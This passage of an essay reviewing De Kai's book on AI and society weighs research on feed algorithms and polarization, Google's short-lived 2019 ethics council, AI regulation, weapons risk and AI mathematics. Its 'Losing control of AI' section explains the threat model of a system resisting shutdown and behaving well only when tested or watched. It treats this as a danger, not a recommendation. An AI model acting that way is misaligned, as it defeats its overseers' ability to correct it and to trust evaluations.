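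The results differ partly because the studies changed feeds in different ways. Putting posts in chronological order doesn't remove hostile ones, and cutting like-minded sources also removes many harmless posts. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and cut exposure to them by 91%. They also recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics. On average, about a tenth of what participants saw before the change was hostile by the researchers' definition, so there was more to remove than in a feed without politics.

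Results also depend on whether researchers switch an algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed for people who had been using the chronological one moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already used it did not move their opinions back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The 2020 experiments removed the algorithm from people who had used it for years, so their null results don't rule out earlier effects. However, even switching X's algorithm on had no significant effect on affective polarization, so this explanation doesn't support the charge that feeds increase hostility.

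The positive effects are small. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree change with the long-term rise in American affective polarization, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of that rise. On their full index, which also asks about friendships across party lines, the change was only 0.027 standard deviations. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the new rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers think a platform-wide change would have a larger effect, since they couldn't alter feeds on phones or change what other people chose to post. That seems likely, but their experiment could not measure the effect of a platform-wide change.

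The evidence supports a modest version of De Kai's charge, that a feed that shows people more hostility makes them somewhat more hostile. It gives less support to his explanation that people turn on each other because feeds hide the other side from them. Levy's result fits that explanation, as does the 0.044 standard deviation fall in polarization among people who received extra news in the trial by Stray and colleagues. But reducing like-minded sources on Facebook made no difference, and Penn CSS Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports four experiments with about 9,000 people in which slanted and balanced recommendations had little effect on political beliefs. None of these experiments isolated the effect of missing context. The nearest evidence is an exploratory analysis by Piccardi and colleagues, in which people who saw a higher proportion of posts with biased readings of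 politicised facts ended up colder towards the other party.

### What a click changes

De Kai's remedy is for ordinary users to treat their clicks as lessons for the algorithm. There is good evidence that a person's own feed responds to what they do. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts and copied one account's viewing history to others, so that they could compare otherwise identical accounts that behaved differently. An account that searched for sports betting and then watched every betting video it came across soon had a feed in which 44.5% of videos were about betting, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

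Getting a topic out of the feed took more effort. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed when a test account kept watching them, 16% when it skipped them and 4.75% when it marked them "Not Interested". That button is in the Share menu or behind a long press, where many users will never find it. When accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, it returned strongly in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for betting. These figures may not hold for long, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform reproduce poorly and date quickly.

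Cooking is a topic, though, not a perspective, and De Kai wants people to seek out other perspectives. A feed may make that harder. Levy found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets they had chosen to follow than from like-minded ones. In the American Economic Association's example, a liberal who follows Fox News sees fewer Fox posts than a liberal who follows MSNBC sees from MSNBC.

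The closest test of De Kai's advice is *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users. For some of them, a browser extension played videos from reliable, balanced news channels in a hidden tab for two weeks, so that YouTube's system treated the videos as the user's own viewing. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which reanalysed the data, the share of news was 12 percentage points higher in these users' feeds than in the control group's, and 16 points higher in what they watched. Their recommendations also became less one-sided, especially for conservatives.

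Other participants saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, but it had no observable effect on what they watched. The experiment therefore supports De Kai's account of how viewing trains a feed more than his plan to persuade people to change what they view. A book may persuade better than a banner, though it reaches fewer people. Even the users whose feeds did change showed no change in affective polarization.

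None of these studies measured whether one person's clicks alter a stranger's feed, but sharing can put a post directly in front of other people. If Uncle Mike decides not to pass on the video of the beating, his friends won't get it from him, whatever the recommender system has learned. This may still do little to reduce polarization, since removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on it. Stray and colleagues expect some benefit to spread from person to person, because less polarized users like and share material that is less polarizing. To measure that spread, researchers would have to change what many people in a community click on and share, then look at their neighbours' feeds.

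## Google's 2019 ethics council, regulation and catastrophic risk

De Kai also blames AI-driven feeds for the collapse of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which he had just joined. Google created the council after employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images and could have made drone strikes more accurate. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

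Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members, including De Kai, were to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Like De Kai, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath and Bubacarr Bah of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences came from computing and mathematics. The other members were Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi; the retired American diplomat William Burns; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

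Acquisti withdrew that weekend, and the only reason he gave, on Twitter, was that he did not believe this was the right forum. On Monday 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter that called James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal. Common Dreams (2019) reported that Gibbens's appointment also revived the argument over military work. By Thursday more than 2,300 employees had signed the letter, according to the organisers' tweet in The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). That day Google told Vox that it was closing the council, which had lasted nine days and never met (*Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

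### What the protest was about

In the preface to *Raising AI*, De Kai argues that the media exaggerated the council's role. Google paid him nothing. The council had no power over the company, which had just spent six months building three levels of oversight into its own management. As a group set up by Google, it "obviously wasn't 'independent'". Its job was to bring in views from outside what he calls Google's "California culture bubble". He writes that AI-powered social media amplified everyone's fears, and that misinformation whipped even Google's own employees into a frenzy.

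Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, confirms De Kai's description of the council's role, writing that it was never meant to have executive control. Its members were going to spend a whole day of the first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. She believed that everyone would be less safe because this review never happened, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council.

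De Kai's explanation of the protest is less convincing. As an example of the misinformation, he says the BBC described ATEAC as an independent oversight board. A BBC report republished by Citi Newsroom does call it "an independent group set up to oversee" Google's AI work, but that report was about the council's closure, so it came too late to provoke the protest. The employees' case also did not depend on the mistake. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* quotes their complaint that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", which applies whether she was an adviser or an overseer.

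De Kai also leaves out most of what the employees said. The only offence he mentions is a tweet by James against transgender people's access to the restrooms they prefer. According to Kowitt, the letter also cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. The employees also argued that AI's harms follow older patterns of discrimination. Their examples, reprinted in St Leger's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*, include systems that don't recognise trans people and systems that profile immigrants. They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making", according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*. These omissions bring De Kai's summary of the protest close to neginformation, by his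 own definition.

De Kai and the employees both wanted Google to listen to outsiders, but they disagreed about which ones. By his reasoning, Google should hear from conservatives because its products affect them and its staff seldom meet them. James (2019) made much the same case in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her, and compared the hostility she faced to what she met in 1961 as one of the black children who integrated a white school in Richmond. The employees thought that someone who opposes legal protection for a group should not advise on technology that may harm that group. This disagreement was about values and would have existed without any social media feed to amplify it.

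According to The Register, Floridi supported the campaign against James but chose to stay on the council and argue with her. "Frenzy" is therefore a poor description of at least one of her critics. Bryson blamed Google for neither explaining its choice nor correcting it.

Other critics objected to the limits that De Kai cites in the council's defence. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, a dozen specialists explained what had gone wrong. De Kai is right that ATEAC was only advisory, but Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness considered that its main flaw and said such a group must have authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of such fast-developing products.

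### Uranium, climate and liability

On the Monday the employees' letter appeared, De Kai was telling Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that controls on AI could not do enough. In *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*, he called some people's hope of controlling the technology as governments control uranium "wishful thinking", and said the priority was to change human culture. He writes more strongly in the book's epilogue that "no amount of legal code can compensate for improper parenting".

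De Kai does want rules, though. In a 2023 *Interview Of The Week* with The Innovator, he proposed that companies list the unintended consequences their AI systems might have and publish the list beside their privacy policies. If a company then said it hadn't known something would happen, he would treat that as negligence and make it liable. The proposal has some force because people who sue for negligence usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a published list would help them do that. For the same reason, a company's lawyers would want the list to be short and vague, so a regulator would have to check it against what the company's staff had warned of.

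When discussing relations between countries, De Kai prefers to compare AI to climate change. In 2025 he told the South China Morning Post, in *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, that AI changes the social climate in which everyone lives, and that a race between the United States and China is the wrong way to think about it. The comparison fits the way AI's effects cross borders and build up from many small contributions, but it fits the incentives less well. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself and shares the benefit with the world. A country that builds better AI keeps much of the benefit, in money and military power, so its government could agree with everything De Kai says about the social climate and still want to be ahead.

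In the 2023 interview, De Kai said he wanted to "de-escalate the AI arms race dynamics". He said that HKUST and Tsinghua University in Beijing would hold a summit that December with heavy participation from Europe and the United States. Climate policy is a discouraging model for someone who thinks time is short, since global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992.

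The book is careless about who wants regulation. De Kai writes that the heads of big technology companies "have actually begged for regulation", and names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. He cites no source and backs the claim with an aside about Detroit carmakers. The LessWrong reviewer who rejected the idea of users as parents called this a perfect example of neginformation. The reviewer pointed out that Bezos had offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules. Zuckerberg had signed an open letter complaining of "fragmented and inconsistent" European privacy regulation, and wanted simpler rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' data.

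The reviewer is right about the word "begged" but overlooks some evidence on De Kai's side. Technology chiefs do ask for regulation, though often for the kind they could most easily accept. In March 2019, Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Bezos said later that year that it made sense to regulate face recognition and that Amazon was working on proposals. OpenAI would have been a better example than either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the company, asks for a comprehensive federal framework built on laws that American states have already tried. A single national framework could suit a company that would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states.

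### The Future Society

De Kai has also worked on policy through The Future Society, an AI governance think tank. In 2023 he said the group was "literally helping draft passages in the EU AI Act", the European Union's main AI law. He still appears to be on its board. His Penguin Random House author page lists him as an independent director, as does a Speakers Connect biography written shortly before his book came out in paperback in June 2026.

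The organisation's recent work focuses on "red lines", things that no AI system should be allowed to do. In September 2025 it helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. That December it brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports ideas that had notable support there, though not full consensus. They fall into seven areas, one of which is loss of human control, listed separately from weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people.

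One proposal was to ban AI systems from updating themselves while in use. A model would then change only when its developers retrained it, whereas a child learns from every day's experience. Another proposal was to require companies that supply computing power to log large AI jobs, so that regulators could see where the most capable models are being trained. Such oversight would be closer to uranium control than De Kai thought realistic in 2019. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. The participants also recognised that logging is weakened as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

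In September 2026 the organisation suggested how countries outside the US–China race could build the technology to verify an agreement to slow AI development. By November, thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and The Future Society responded with five recommendations, starting with rules that governments can verify. These are the organisation's proposals, not necessarily De Kai's.

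### Fear and weapons

Asked whether AI will destroy humanity, De Kai answers in the preface that "humanity is going to destroy humanity before AIs even get a chance to". He thinks feeds make people more afraid of each other while AI puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals, and he expects the two developments to combine. He points to the drones that fighters in Ukraine, Russia, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar make from 3-D printed and commodity parts, and expects bioweapons to follow. In the past only states controlled such weapons. In the 2023 interview, he asked what the chances are that none of the criminals, terrorists and "disgruntled individuals" who get them would launch one out of fear.

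The answer depends on two numbers. If n people could launch an attack, and each has the same independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With invented figures:

| Who has access | Chance that each attacks in a year | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 governments | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 people | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1,000,000 people | 1 in a million | 63% |

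De Kai's worry is therefore reasonable even if almost everyone is peaceful. But the same calculation counts against his priorities. Halving the number of people with access would reduce the 63% to 39%, and so would halving each person's willingness to attack. Governments have some experience of restricting access to dangerous materials, but nobody has much experience of making a million people half as fearful.

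The argument should also treat De Kai's two weapons, drones and pathogens, differently. Drones are already in use, and rules can do little to control the commodity parts used to build them. But most of the fleets he mentions belong to armies and armed groups at war, and a drone kills only where someone sends it. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could do far more damage, but it is much harder to make.

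A person can have excellent instructions and still fail at laboratory work. The best direct test of how much AI helps with that is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

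Models have improved since then, and companies have become more worried in their own assessments. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The lower threshold matters more for De Kai's scenario, since a frightened person with a known pathogen is dangerous enough. Still, a company's decision to treat a model as risky is a precaution and doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could now succeed where those in the trial did not.

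### Losing control of AI

Many researchers fear a different catastrophe, in which nobody means to cause harm. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist being shut down, and to behave well during tests so that its developers release it. According to The Future Society, researchers have already observed advanced systems that act differently when they detect that people are watching. A child can similarly learn to be polite only when adults are in the room.

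De Kai doesn't really answer this argument. His claim that people will destroy themselves first is only about the order of events, and if they don't, the later danger remains. Calling fear itself the biggest fear doesn't help either, because some fears are justified.

De Kai has encountered this argument. On the Secure Talk Podcast, he recalled a meeting in Puerto Rico that the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute convened shortly before the pandemic. Four speakers debated what would happen to humanity with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The possibilities were that AIs would kill people, keep them like pets or zoo animals, absorb their uploaded minds, or merge with them. De Kai argued for merging, and he sees phones as a crude beginning. He dismissed the possibility that AIs would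 kill people by asking who would want that. His question gives a good reason not to choose that outcome, but people who worry about losing control of AI think it could happen without anyone choosing it.

His preface, interviews and biographies don't mention him signing either of the two best-known public statements on catastrophic AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A biography could easily leave out a signature, so the omission is weak evidence of his opinion.

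De Kai could reply that he never called these dangers imaginary, only a distraction from present harm. I think the most useful thing he could add is that his own remedy helps here too. The participants in London thought that any universal limit on runaway AI would need coordination between the United States and China, and two frightened governments are less likely to trust each other.

 The complaint about distraction is weaker, since the same 76 experts managed to discuss manipulation, children's safety and loss of control in one afternoon.

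### "Weak" AI and the proofs of 2026

De Kai's order of events is easier to accept if AI is not yet very capable, and in 2025 he thought it wasn't. The book, as quoted by Mindplex, calls today's systems "weak AI" that can do only "the three Rs" of regurgitation, routine and remixing. To reach human-level intelligence, "big and dumb" systems would first have to become "small and smart". On the podcast he spoke of "parlor tricks" and "artificial stupidity", but added that this would change very fast.

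Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof and a version that a computer can check line by line. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI.

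A model can't regurgitate a proof that nobody has written, and a problem that defeated specialists for decades is not routine. Human mathematicians also combine earlier ideas in their proofs, so calling an AI's proof a remix doesn't identify a weakness. Still, the proofs don't show that AI can do everything a person can. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz reports that the model behind the 722 manuscripts had been given about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

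The proofs also don't refute De Kai's point about data. No mathematician reads trillions of words before proving a theorem, so a model trained on that much text may still be a slow learner, even if it does something brilliant. But his comparison with the 15 million words a four-year-old has heard exaggerates the gap, because a child also learns from years of seeing and touching things, as his own image of the blindfolded child implies.

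But inefficient learning offers little protection against either kind of catastrophe. A company needs to train a model on trillions of words only once, and it can then run thousands of copies without repeating the training.
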